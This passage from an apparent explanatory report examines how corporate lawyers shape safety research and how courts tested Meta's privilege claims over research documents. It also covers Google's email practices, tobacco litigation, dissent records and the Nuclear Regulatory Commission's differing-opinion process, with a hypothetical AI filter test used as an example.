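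Lawyers were not responsible for every cancelled study. Meta approved and then dropped Project Horton, Savage's proposed study of better ways to work out users' ages, and neither Meta nor Savage attributes the cancellation to a lawyer. The company said that research leaders dropped the study because Meta was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage answered that the parental controls were already public when Meta approved Horton, so they couldn't explain the change of mind.

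As Savage points out, Horton also shows a weakness in Meta's figure of 180 studies, because a company can approve a study and never run it. The figure would be good evidence against a total ban on youth research, but the researchers don't allege one. The proposals that Meta refused or changed would be a better check. In a September 2025 letter, ten U.S. senators asked Meta for the proposals about minors that had gone through its "Social Issues Protocol", an extra review for research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. They also asked who had rejected or altered each one and why.

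### Changing the questions and the data

Sattizahn's early VR research found that 44% of users had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks. Harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He says Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his work because the answers were too "risky" to know.

In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) recalls telling the lawyer who gave the instruction that he objected to it. He says she agreed that it was ridiculous but said they had to do it. This is one person's memory of a conversation. If it's accurate, later surveys could still count incidents of harassment but could no longer show how badly they affected people, so the product would have looked better in the results without any improvement in VR.

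The senators similarly allege in their letter that researchers could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. In the footnotes, they cite company documents as evidence that the Social Issues Protocol existed, but only the researchers' sworn declarations for the restriction on survey questions.

The most serious allegation concerns research in Germany, where a mother and her elder son talked to Meta's researchers about a younger son's use of VR, and the researchers learned of sexual harm to a child under 13. Sattizahn says Meta ordered him to erase the evidence. *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* (Crouse, 2025) dates the alleged deletion to 2023. Meta said that any such deletion would have been to comply with American children's privacy law and the EU's GDPR, which require firms to delete information collected from under-13s without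 a parent's consent.

Sattizahn and Savage reply that neither law applied, because the team didn't interview the child or record identifying details, and that the mother consented anyway. They probably understate how much the GDPR covers, since it applies to information about an identifiable child even if someone else supplies it. A recording of his mother and brother might well identify him. But the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, so Meta could have deleted the recording and kept an anonymous note that a family had reported sexual approaches to a child under 13. Privacy law is therefore a reasonable explanation for deleting the recording, but it doesn't adequately explain why the finding was deleted too.

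Interview studies of people who work on AI show that privacy rules can also affect research in less dramatic ways. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners working in and around algorithmic fairness for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021). Many couldn't get the demographic data they felt they needed to detect bias, and privacy law and company policy were among the obstacles. A fairness team that doesn't know users' ethnicity can't easily find out whether a model works worse for one ethnic group, even if nobody meant to prevent the team from checking.

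Legal requirements can also help researchers. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues worked with 23 practitioners for a 2023 study of collaboration on AI fairness. They found that people short of resources often attached fairness checks to reviews the firm already required, such as privacy assessments, though some worried that this compromised the work. Neither study set out to measure lawyers' influence, and interviews with a few dozen volunteers can't show how often lawyers block or rescue a study.

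### Editing the findings and choosing the readers

Savage says that Meta's lawyers edited reports to remove information or make it more abstract. Sattizahn says that, with rare exceptions, the lawyers reviewed and edited the results of every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. These statements directly contradict Meta's, though part of the disagreement may be about what counts as editing. If a lawyer suggests a change and a research manager tells the researcher to accept it, the company can call the lawyer's part advice, while the researcher sees a lawyer rewriting a finding. Savage says that research managers repeatedly told her team to defer to counsel. If so, it matters little who typed the change, because the researcher couldn't refuse it. Saved drafts and the comments on them would show which description is accurate.

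Sattizahn describes one edit in enough detail to examine. He says Meta told him to describe the harms he had found as industry-wide rather than specific to its VR products, although his data showed otherwise. Whether counsel's objection was justified depends on whom he surveyed. A survey of Meta's customers alone can't show whether other companies' headsets cause the same harms, so it would support neither description. "Users of Meta headsets reported these harms" would be accurate, and a lawyer who wanted only accuracy could have proposed it.

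Legal review can limit who sees a report. Savage had to have her lawyer review anything she wrote for a reader other than her manager, and she says counsel controlled who could receive reports. When she was looking into harm to children in VR, a Facebook researcher gave her a thorough document on how children bully each other there, and asked her not to pass it on or say where she got it. Companies have legitimate reasons to limit circulation, since research files can contain personal information and employees do leak. But designers of a new social product need to know what went wrong on the old one, and they can't rely on colleagues secretly sharing documents to find out.

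Sattizahn and Savage described their own work under oath, and the group supplied thousands of pages of documents. But Meta's lawyers haven't given their side in as much detail, and no court has decided whether the accounts of the VR research are true. Judges have ruled on whether four other Meta documents are privileged, which is a separate question.

### Copying lawyers into emails at Google

Google's "Communicate With Care" training told employees to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive subjects so that the messages would be privileged, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Employees followed the advice so diligently that Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of documents, which they had to hand over after a review because they weren't privileged. Judge Amit Mehta criticised the practice in August 2024,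 in his ruling that Google had illegally monopolised internet search.

The Justice Department had gone further in its request for sanctions, alleging that employees also added sham requests for legal advice. Google replied that the government had misread three slides out of more than 4.5 million documents, and that the slides gave employees legitimate guidance on asking in-house counsel about subjects with obvious legal implications.

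Some of the labelling was probably due to confusion. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitting that he marked emails as privileged simply to indicate that they were confidential. But at least one of the company's lawyers knew that the two were different. In a message that came out in a lawsuit by the games company Epic, the lawyer called the habit of copying in lawyers "fake privilege", according to The Irish Times' *How Google spent 15 years creating a culture of concealment* (2024). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, said the phrase disappointed and surprised him.

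Google also failed to preserve evidence. From 2008 its chat system deleted employees' messages after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting, and this continued after the company had received notice to preserve evidence. Mehta wrote that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He imposed no sanctions, because the government had proved its case without them, but warned that Google might not avoid them in a future case. In a later case over advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google's misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. She didn't impose sanctions either, for much the same reason.

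Technical work can be harder to classify than an email with a lawyer copied in. In the advertising case, the Justice Department's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel* (2025) asked the court for analyses that non-lawyers at Google had been doing since at least 2020 of how difficult it would be to break up the company's business. Google (2025) answered that such papers were undisputedly work product and that the only dispute was how strongly the law protected them. A safety engineer's study of how to fix a fault could be just as hard to classify.

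The Google findings are about competition law, so they don't show that any firm hid safety research this way. But judges made them after reading the documents, and the same habits would damage a safety assessment. At the companion-app firm, the researcher might first have mentioned in a chat that the test messages sounded as if adults had written them. If the chat was deleted overnight, anyone who later found the slang test in the files would not know why the researcher ran it.

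### What tobacco companies' lawyers did

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had sued tobacco companies as Connecticut's attorney general, told the Meta hearing that the parallel with technology companies was "indisputable". He reasoned that the tobacco industry's own documents showed its dishonesty, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 119-255*.

After a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler found in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) that cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, and that lawyers were central to the scheme. The lawyers told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, vetted scientific papers and made baseless claims of privilege. The companies jointly funded the Council for Tobacco Research, whose scientific advisers chose many of its grants, but lawyers selected a separate set of "special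 projects" that could help the industry in court or in public debate.

The special projects don't resemble what the Meta researchers describe, since nobody alleges that Meta's lawyers commissioned studies to cast doubt on the dangers of VR. Victor DeNoble's experience at Philip Morris is closer. He found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that the drug was addictive. The company made him withdraw a paper on the work and closed his laboratory in 1984. The public learned little about the experiments until he testified to Congress ten years later. The tobacco case is very weak evidence about Meta, but it shows how long a company can keep an inconvenient result to itself.

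### The case for letting lawyers read drafts

Employees often write carelessly, and a lawyer may be the first reader to ask what they mean. Suppose an engineer reads one complaint and writes "this feature is killing kids". In a lawsuit, that sentence may look like the company's finding, although the engineer had no data on deaths. A lawyer who asks what the engineer actually saw can get a more accurate sentence, such as "a parent reported that her son saw self-harm videos in his feed". Lawyers also know which ordinary words have a legal meaning, such as "defective", which an engineer may use to mean only that a product has a bug.

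In-house lawyers worry a good deal about damaging internal documents. In 2023 their professional body, the Association of Corporate Counsel, published a guide called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. The usual advice is to state facts, mark guesses as guesses, and leave out exaggeration and legal conclusions. Most of this would improve a safety assessment even if there were no risk of a lawsuit.

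Google's training shows how such advice can go wrong. According to Mehta's opinion, the company told employees to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance". An employee who has to write "a lot of users chose us" instead of giving the measured share leaves out information. A safety team's reports would lose information in the same way if counsel banned "unsafe" or "addictive" without asking whether the evidence supported the word.

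Savage objects that lawyers aren't qualified to judge the quality of research. She is right about sampling and statistics. Another researcher should check those, and counsel should check legal terms and personal information. The defence that lawyers correct loose sentences justifies their comments on wording, but it does much less to justify their power to refuse a study or decide who reads it.

### Two edits of the slang finding

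Comparing the original and edited versions with the test records can show whether an edit clarifies or distorts. An edit clarifies if the person deciding on the launch would get a more accurate idea of what the records show from reading only the edited version than from reading the original, and distorts if that idea would be less accurate.

A lawyer's motive for an edit doesn't determine whether it improves the draft. Counsel may delete the word "negligent" purely to protect the firm and still improve the sentence. Outsiders seldom learn the motive, because the legal advice behind an edit is often privileged.

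At the companion-app firm, suppose the researcher's draft said: "The filter misses 12% of teenagers' self-harm messages. Launching it would be negligent." Counsel might suggest this instead:

> In a test of 200 messages written in teenage slang, the filter missed 24 (12%). We don't know how often real users write this way. I would not release the app yet.

The edit clarifies the draft, which wrongly applied the 12% to all of teenagers' messages when the researcher had measured it only on slang. The edit removes the legal conclusion but keeps the number, the sample and the researcher's opinion. A product manager who reads the edited version knows what the firm has to find out next.

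Counsel might instead suggest:

> The filter met the 5% limit. A small exploratory test of informal language was inconclusive.

The edit is misleading, although a lawyer could defend every phrase in it. The filter did pass the main test, and the slang test was small and doesn't settle how often the filter would miss messages in use. But even the low end of the slang test's confidence interval is above the firm's limit. A product manager who reads "inconclusive" will assume that nobody has found a problem.

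Caveats can do the same harm if lawyers add them only to bad news. Suppose the report gives both results but adds "small sample, interpret with caution" to the 12% and nothing to the 4%. The main test was flawed too, because its messages sounded like an adult's, and the product manager would need to know about both flaws.

Applying the test later requires both the original draft and the final report, so the firm has to keep them. Someone other than the lawyer who made the edit also has to compare them. The safety researcher is the obvious choice, with a second researcher to settle disagreements.

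When lawyers change a study before it runs, there are no results to compare, but the firm can still ask what the decision-maker will no longer be able to learn. On Sattizahn's account, the survey without its questions on emotional harm fails this test badly, because Meta's managers would have gone on deciding how to run a social VR product without asking its users whether it was hurting them.

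## Claiming privilege and how courts test the claim

An outsider needs the drafts to judge whether a lawyer's edit clarified or distorted a safety finding, but a firm facing a lawsuit may withhold them as privileged. In the United States, the firm's lawyers first decide whether each document is privileged. Their opponents have to challenge that decision without having read the document, and a judge settles any disputes the two sides can't. The lawsuits over harm to teenagers on Meta's platforms have tested every stage of this procedure, and judges in Washington and California reached opposite conclusions about the same four documents.

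### Withholding, logging and clawing back

Suppose a teenager is seriously harmed while using the companion app, and the family sues. In discovery, the family's lawyers ask for everything the firm has on the self-harm filter. Reviewers for the firm sort through the files, often with software that searches for lawyers' names. They should hand over the slang test in full, because the researcher ran it as ordinary safety work. If an email to counsel mixes a legal question with a plan for repairing the filter, they can black out the question and hand over the rest.

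The firm must then list what it has withheld in a privilege log. Each entry has to describe the document well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without giving away the advice. The family's lawyers can learn almost nothing from "Email reflecting legal advice". "Email from safety researcher to in-house counsel asking whether the firm may market the app as safe for teenagers" shows that someone asked a lawyer a legal question. The family's lawyers still couldn't learn from this entry that the filter missed 12% of the slang messages, so they depend on the firm having produced the test itself.

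Reviewers who sort thousands of files sometimes hand over a privileged one by mistake. The firm can demand it back, which lawyers call clawback, and the other side must stop using it until a judge has ruled on any dispute. Federal judges often issue an order under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence declaring that handing over a document in the case doesn't waive privilege. eDiscovery Today's *Privilege Was Not Waived* (2022) describes an antitrust lawsuit in which Meta used such an order to take back nine emails, or parts of emails, from a two-day exchange in 2018. The judge sided with Meta on all but one.

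Clawback lets firms recover privileged documents they handed over by honest mistake, which should make them more willing to produce documents whose privilege is doubtful. Firms are still tempted to withhold too much, because the opponent may never notice and the usual remedy is only an order to produce what they should have produced anyway.

When the two sides disagree over a privilege claim, the judge can read the document privately, or "in camera". In a lawsuit by authors over Meta's AI training, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* begins with such a reading. It then considers the authors' arguments that the document wasn't privileged and that, if it was, an exception applied. The firm generally has to prove that a document is privileged, including that it hasn't waived the privilege, and its opponent then has to prove that an exception applies.

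Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted two datasets, Books1 and Books2. According to Stein (2026), the federal judge in the case, OpenAI's lawyers said they didn't believe there were any reasons that weren't privileged. The authors replied that OpenAI had waived its privilege by already giving one reason, "non-use". They argued that a company shouldn't be able to offer a harmless explanation and then keep the rest of its reasons secret.

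### The crime-fraud exception

Privilege exists partly so that lawyers can talk clients out of breaking the law. A client who wants a lawyer's help to commit a fraud defeats that purpose, and in 1933 the U.S. Supreme Court said that such a client "will have no help from the law". This crime-fraud exception covers ongoing or planned wrongdoing. An executive keeps the privilege when admitting a past fraud to a defence lawyer, but not when asking how to hide the next one.

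Courts differ on what wrongdoing triggers the crime-fraud exception to privilege. Courts in the District of Columbia extend it beyond crime and fraud to other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". In a dispute about research, the most likely example is spoliation, the destruction or improper alteration of evidence.

Courts also differ on how much proof they require. In the District, the opponent must show probable cause, meaning enough to make a reasonable person believe that the client sought advice to further misconduct and then misused it. Federal courts in California follow the Ninth Circuit's 2007 ruling in the litigation over the music service Napster, which requires a preponderance of the evidence in civil cases, so the judge must find it more likely than not that the exception applies. Probable cause has no exact numerical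 threshold, but less than an even chance can satisfy it. A judge who thought there was a 40% chance of misconduct might therefore order a company to hand over its lawyers' advice in Washington but would have to refuse in San Francisco.

The opponent usually has to make this case without seeing the document, which would be very hard if judges couldn't read it either. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed judges to read the document privately if the opponent first gives a reasonable basis for thinking that it may reveal evidence of the crime or fraud.

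### Four documents about research on teenagers

In October 2022, federal courts began grouping lawsuits that accuse social media companies of harming young users. This arrangement, called multidistrict litigation, puts the cases before one judge for pretrial proceedings. A year later, the District of Columbia sued Meta separately in its own court under its consumer protection law.

The files Meta gave the District included four documents, dated between 12 November 2022 and 7 July 2023, in which researchers told each other what the company's lawyers had advised. Researchers can relay legal advice to colleagues without losing the privilege, and the District's lawyers alerted Meta when they noticed the contents. Meta clawed the documents back, and in August 2025 the District asked the court to rule that they weren't privileged.

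Judge Yvonne Williams ruled for the District on 23 October 2025 in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, but rejected two of its three arguments.

The District argued that Meta had described the documents too poorly in its privilege log to claim privilege. Williams agreed that the log was inadequate, and she was "perplexed" by Meta's argument that an agreement about logs in the federal litigation excused it in her court. But she had read the documents herself, and both sides accepted that they generally contained legal advice, so she assumed they were privileged despite the poor log. That was a sensible way to deal with four documents the District had already seen, but it wouldn't help an opponent who knows about a document only from a vague log entry.

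The District also argued that Meta had waived its privilege. In October 2021 the company's head of global affairs had publicly denied that Meta commissions research and then brushes it "under the carpet". Some of the researchers in the four documents had later testified about lawyers' involvement in research, and the District said their testimony contradicted their messages. Williams found no waiver, because neither the executive nor the researchers had disclosed any specific legal advice. Waiver depends on revealing a confidence, so a company can publicly deny burying research and still withhold its lawyers' messages on the subject.

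The District won on the crime-fraud exception. According to Williams, two of the documents relayed advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators might use them. Another was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the last was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. She noted that Meta was already facing the federal lawsuits when counsel told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research.

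Williams concluded there was probable cause to believe Meta had sought and followed advice to "obfuscate" its potential liability. She stressed in a footnote that she wasn't deciding whether it had done so. Meta told Bloomberg Law that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025).

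She doesn't discuss in her order whether the original versions still existed. This is the order's weakest point, because a lawyer who suggests changes to a draft that the company keeps has done something much less serious than one who gets rid of the only copy.

Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused on 5 January 2026, saying the company couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). She also declined to let Meta appeal immediately, according to *Judge Blocks Meta's Bid to Hide Key Documents* by Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents families suing the company. The new deadline for handing over the documents was 12 January (MLex, 2026, *DC judge requires Meta to turn over clawed-back documents to AG*).

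### The same documents in California

That day, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who handles disputes over evidence in the federal litigation, refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to the same four documents. Field (2026) reported the decision two days later in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. Berman (2026) quotes Kang's reasoning at length in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*.

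Kang accepted that advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, can lose its privilege when a lawsuit is under way or foreseeable. But after reading the documents and questioning both sides, he didn't think that had happened. He found that the first two documents contained a discussion of possible changes to the proposal for a study called MYST, but the researchers had ultimately left the language as it was. The disputed messages in the third didn't mention altering evidence, and at most the lawyers had discussed redesigning the study. In the fourth, the lawyers had suggested changes to presentation slides, and the slides had changed.

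Kang ruled as he did because Meta said it still had the versions from before the lawyers' advice. He ordered the company to produce them so that the plaintiffs could compare the texts and use the differences at trial. He found "no irreversible or unreviewable alteration of evidence", but left the plaintiffs free to return if the earlier versions turned out not to exist. Berman adds that the federal rule on lost electronic evidence allows sanctions only if the evidence can't be restored or replaced, so there was arguably no spoliation to punish.

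Kang acknowledged that Williams had reached a different conclusion. He pointed out that she was applying the District's law, whose test isn't identical to the Ninth Circuit's, and that her decision didn't bind him.

On 15 January, the California state court in Los Angeles, which handles a parallel group of lawsuits, also refused to apply the exception. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes the ruling, which allows lawyers to advise in confidence on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, so long as evidence about the research "is not destroyed and is not concealed in litigation". The plaintiffs could criticise the research and any decision not to publish it, but they couldn't obtain the lawyers' messages that might explain the company's choices.

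| Court | What the plaintiffs had to show | What the judge relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Superior Court, 23 October 2025 | Probable cause of a crime, fraud or comparable misconduct | Lawyers advised changes to limit liability while related lawsuits were under way | Meta must hand over the four documents |
| Federal court in California, 12 January 2026 | The exception under Ninth Circuit law, which requires a preponderance in civil cases | Versions from before and after the advice survived | Lawyers' advice stays privileged, but Meta must produce the versions |
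| California state court, 15 January 2026 | That someone destroyed evidence about the research or concealed it in litigation | The parties' evidence showed neither | Lawyers' advice stays privileged |

The companion-app firm's privilege claims would depend heavily on which court hears the case. Suppose that after the family sues, counsel tells the researcher to drop a planned follow-up to the slang test, then to change "missed 12%" to "inconclusive" in a draft, and finally to delete the 24 messages that the filter missed. Under Williams's reasoning, all three instructions could lose privilege, because each would make the firm's liability harder to prove. Under the California rulings, only the instruction to delete would be at serious risk of losing it, if the firm kept the original draft and test plan and produced them.

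The California approach is better at separating ordinary drafting advice from the destruction of evidence, but it depends on plaintiffs learning that earlier versions exist. Meta produced some of the versions that reassured Kang only after he ordered it to, and the plaintiffs knew to ask because Meta had accidentally given the four documents to the District. The approach also does little about research that never happens. Comparing two versions of a proposal can show that someone removed a question, but not how teenagers would have answered it.

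Kang took the same approach in a later dispute, in which state attorneys general wanted an employee's messages with in-house lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck. On 18 May 2026 he ordered Meta to produce the original deck but ruled that the messages were privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

### Whether routine advice is in danger

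Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals, the District's highest court, to overturn Williams's orders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, filed their brief supporting Meta. They argued that Williams had treated ordinary legal work as misconduct. Under her test, even the usual advice on careful writing could count as "obfuscating" liability, because it may make a later lawsuit harder to win.

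In the brief, the business groups also criticised the reason Williams gave in January 2026, that the messages were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud". They argued that evidence of a fraud isn't the same as advice that helped to commit one, and that Williams hadn't connected the internal messages to any misleading statement to the public. The groups thought that if relevance to a fraud claim were enough, opponents could demand a company's legal advice whenever they accused it of fraud, and companies would then consult lawyers less and censor themselves more.

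Their procedural complaint is strong too. Williams refused to consider sworn statements from Meta employees, while Kang relied partly on them. A judge who finds a message suspicious should let the company explain it before ordering disclosure, because a chat between two colleagues can easily misreport what a lawyer said. *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*, a summary by Lawyers for Civil Justice of its own brief, also argues for limiting the exception to cases where the advice itself advanced the crime or fraud. The group campaigns on rules for civil lawsuits.

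The District's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, had already answered Meta's version of these arguments in November 2025, when the company asked Williams to reconsider. His main point, according to *DC judge correctly ruled Meta likely violated crime-fraud exemption, DC AG says* (Hughes, 2025), was that several state attorneys general were investigating Meta when its lawyers gave the advice. The District had told Williams earlier that the lawyers were having research altered to "stymie" those investigations. Schwalb also argued that Meta should hand over the documents because "the cat is out of the bag", according to MLex's *DC opposes Meta motion to reconsider order* (2025). That is a poor argument, since clawback exists for documents that the other side has already seen.

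The business groups are right that "obfuscate" is too loose a test. At the companion-app firm, the lawyer who deleted "negligent" and kept the 12% made the report more accurate and the firm harder to sue. But calling the advice in the four documents routine is less convincing if Williams described it correctly. Removing a passage because investigators could use it is different from correcting a careless sentence. Kang read two of the same documents as a discussion of possible wording that led to no changes, which would be much less troubling.

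The Court of Appeals declined to intervene on 16 July 2026, without settling which judge was right. Meta had asked for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order by which a higher court corrects a lower one before the case ends. Under the court's test, quoted in MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), Meta could succeed only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that it had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. Meta could fail that test even if Williams was wrong, so the decision left her orders standing without endorsing her view of the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page about the case (2026) describes the result in similarly narrow terms.

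### When lawyers comment on ongoing research

Plaintiffs don't need the crime-fraud exception if the lawyer's message was never legal advice. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal litigation, considered whether lawyers' communications were legal advice in August 2026, during a jury trial of states' claims against Meta. The states wanted Jason Sattizahn, the former VR researcher, to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta objected that those conversations were privileged.

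The judge refused to block the witness's testimony as a whole. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which privilege doesn't protect. She said she wouldn't enforce a claim that "a lawyer with a business hat on told him to change things". She would still consider each conversation separately, and she upheld Meta's privilege claim over one exhibit consisting entirely of a lawyer's opinion.

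This approach fits safety research better than an argument about fraud. A judge can apply it without accusing the lawyer of misconduct, whether or not anyone kept the earlier draft. It also gives in-house counsel a reason to keep legal advice separate from comments on methods and findings. However, it is uncertain how widely the approach applies. Gonzalez Rogers was speaking in court during one trial, and she noted that California's state courts apply a different test of privilege from the federal one. The Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a similar case. Gonzalez Rogers also doubted that his work on VR was relevant to claims about Instagram and Facebook.

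She explained that if a lawyer's privileged message led a researcher to turn report "A" into report "A1", the message would stay secret, but the researcher could generally tell a jury what was in A. David Levine, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the newspaper that this protects the privilege while letting in the facts. At the companion-app firm, a jury would hear that 12% in the draft became "inconclusive" in the final report, and might well guess what the lawyer had advised.

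A few days later, the trial produced an example from Instagram. Law360's *In re*, a running list of reports on the case, records that in-house counsel had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before Instagram's chief executive saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". He testified that this was "all news to me". Even if Meta kept the original slides for a court to find, he had to run Instagram without the missing data. The California rulings on the four documents protect evidence for later courts, but they don't require a company to give its executives complete information.

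Meta settled with 29 states the next day, but the federal lawsuits by families and school districts continued, and so did the arguments about privilege.

### Tens of thousands of withheld documents

The four documents were a very small part of what Meta had withheld. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Meta had taken 73,841 documents off its privilege logs and produced them, months after the deadline for gathering evidence. Meta argued that it had reviewed its claims voluntarily and that the released files were a small fraction of the more than 2.4 million it had already handed over. The fraction is about 3%, but to judge how reliable the log was, a court would instead need to know what share of the withheld documents Meta had been wrong to withhold.

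During the states' trial, Gonzalez Rogers called some of Meta's redactions "entirely inappropriate". On 2 September the families' lawyers asked her to appoint a special master, an independent expert who reports to the court, because they no longer trusted Meta to check its own claims (Atkins, 2026, *MDL Attys Want Special Master To Vet Meta Privilege Claims*). Three weeks later, after a complaint about a "culture of privilege abuse", she ordered Meta to look again at 300 documents (Atkins, 2026, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). The plaintiffs' lawyers had found company hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation for attorney-client privilege. The hats suggest that employees saw the label often enough to joke about it, but they prove nothing about any particular document.

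By October the dispute covered 170,000 documents. *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge refused to let Meta review them again with an AI tool, and that the company agreed to a new review under a special master. The special master, retired magistrate judge Suzanne Segal, checks a sample of the documents that Meta still wants to withhold.

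The plaintiffs asked for sanctions on 13 November. Infobae's *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports their claim that Meta had by then found that it had wrongly withheld or redacted about 93% of the documents it had re-examined. Segal had found a higher share in her sample. The 93% comes from the plaintiffs' filing, though it describes Meta's own decisions. It may not hold for the rest of the documents, because Meta could have started with its weakest claims. It may also count a document with one unjustified redaction the same as one withheld entirely. Even so, an error rate near that level would mean that Meta's privilege log was a poor guide to what was privileged.

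Meta's spokesperson called the motion "nothing more than a litigation tactic" that turned routine disputes into an advantage with the jury, and its lawyers said they had acted in good faith. Large companies do make many mistakes when they sort millions of files in a hurry, but two earlier cases had given Meta good reason to check its claims carefully before anyone complained. ABA Journal's *Judge sanctions Facebook and BigLaw firm* describes a privacy case in which the company added more than 180,000 documents to its privilege log and later dropped its claims over more than 53,000 of them. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission said Meta had conceded that more than half of a sample of its claims in an antitrust case were unfounded. According to Law & Crime's *Judge Orders Meta to Review Privilege Claims*, a judge then ordered Meta to check 2,500 more, less than 1% of the total.

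Wrongly withholding documents can still harm the other side after the company hands them over. The plaintiffs say they received tens of thousands of files three months before a trial, more than a year and a half after the court's deadline for Meta to produce them. They have those three months to find the important ones and may have lost the chance to question witnesses about them. They want Gonzalez Rogers to tell the jury what Meta did and to limit Meta's ability to contest the use of the late evidence. Meta has until the end of 2026 to finish the review. The trial, over a school district's claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, is due in February 2027.

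## Recording disagreement and escalating it

Suppose the researcher at the companion-app firm writes "I would not release the app yet", and the product manager reads it and launches anyway. Nobody has to answer the researcher, and a year later nobody may remember why the manager disagreed. Some US government agencies require someone senior to reply to a dissent, which is when someone who knows the work states their disagreement with a safety assessment or decision. AI developers have mostly promised something weaker.

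### What a usable record contains

A dissent record should let a stranger work out what the disagreement was and whether the firm dealt with it sensibly. "The app is unsafe" is too vague for that, because no test could show it to be wrong. The researcher at the invented firm could write this instead, and leave the last three entries for the product manager to complete:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
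| Claim | We have not shown that the filter meets the 5% limit for teenagers. I would not launch yet. |
| Evidence | The filter missed 24 of 200 slang messages (12%) and 40 of 1,000 messages in the main test (4%), which sounded as if adults wrote them. Both sets and the filter version are in the test folder. |
| Decision concerned | Approval of the public launch on 1 June |
| Reply | The filter passed the test in our launch policy, and one person chose the slang sample. I won't delay the launch to rebuild the filter. |
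| Who decided | The product manager, on 20 May. The head of safety disagreed. |
| What would change the answer | Before launch, we will count the slang in 500 self-harm messages from the closed trial. If 50 or more contain it, the launch stops until we retrain the filter. |

The last entry keeps the two of them from repeating the same arguments until the launch date. If the measured miss rates are right, the overall rate passes 5% once slang appears in one eighth of real messages, or about 63 in 500. The record sets the trigger lower because a sample can undercount. If the true share were one eighth, a sample of 500 would contain fewer than 50 slang messages only about 4% of the time.

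The record belongs in the ordinary file, not the privileged one. If counsel's advice influenced the product manager, the reply can mention that the manager took legal advice without repeating what the advice was. The reply also has to address the researcher's question about the filter.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Employees who disagree with a draft can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has adopted a position, they can file a "differing professional opinion", or DPO. In the directive that NRC (2023) issued to its staff, a DPO goes through these steps:

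1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally with managers, unless something prevents it.
2. The employee files a form that identifies the disputed position, explains the objection, proposes alternatives and predicts what will happen if the agency doesn't change course. The employee also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity.
3. A programme manager has 10 business days to screen the form and about another 10 to try to broker an agreement.
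4. The agency appoints a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, one of them from a list the employee may supply. Members should have no authority over the employee and, where possible, no part in forming the disputed position.
5. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports within 75 business days.
6. A senior manager has 30 business days to issue a decision with reasons.

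These targets add up to 135 business days, or more than six months. The panel can't consider the employee's qualifications or motives, which are the usual grounds for dismissing a colleague's objections. But its conclusions don't bind the senior manager, who normally runs the office that produced the disputed document. The employee has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's top staff official, who aims to answer within 77 business days of the appeal. Contractors can file a DPO but can't appeal.

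Employees who fear for their careers can ask a manager to file for them and relay messages. The NRC doesn't accept fully anonymous DPOs, since a panel needs to question someone.

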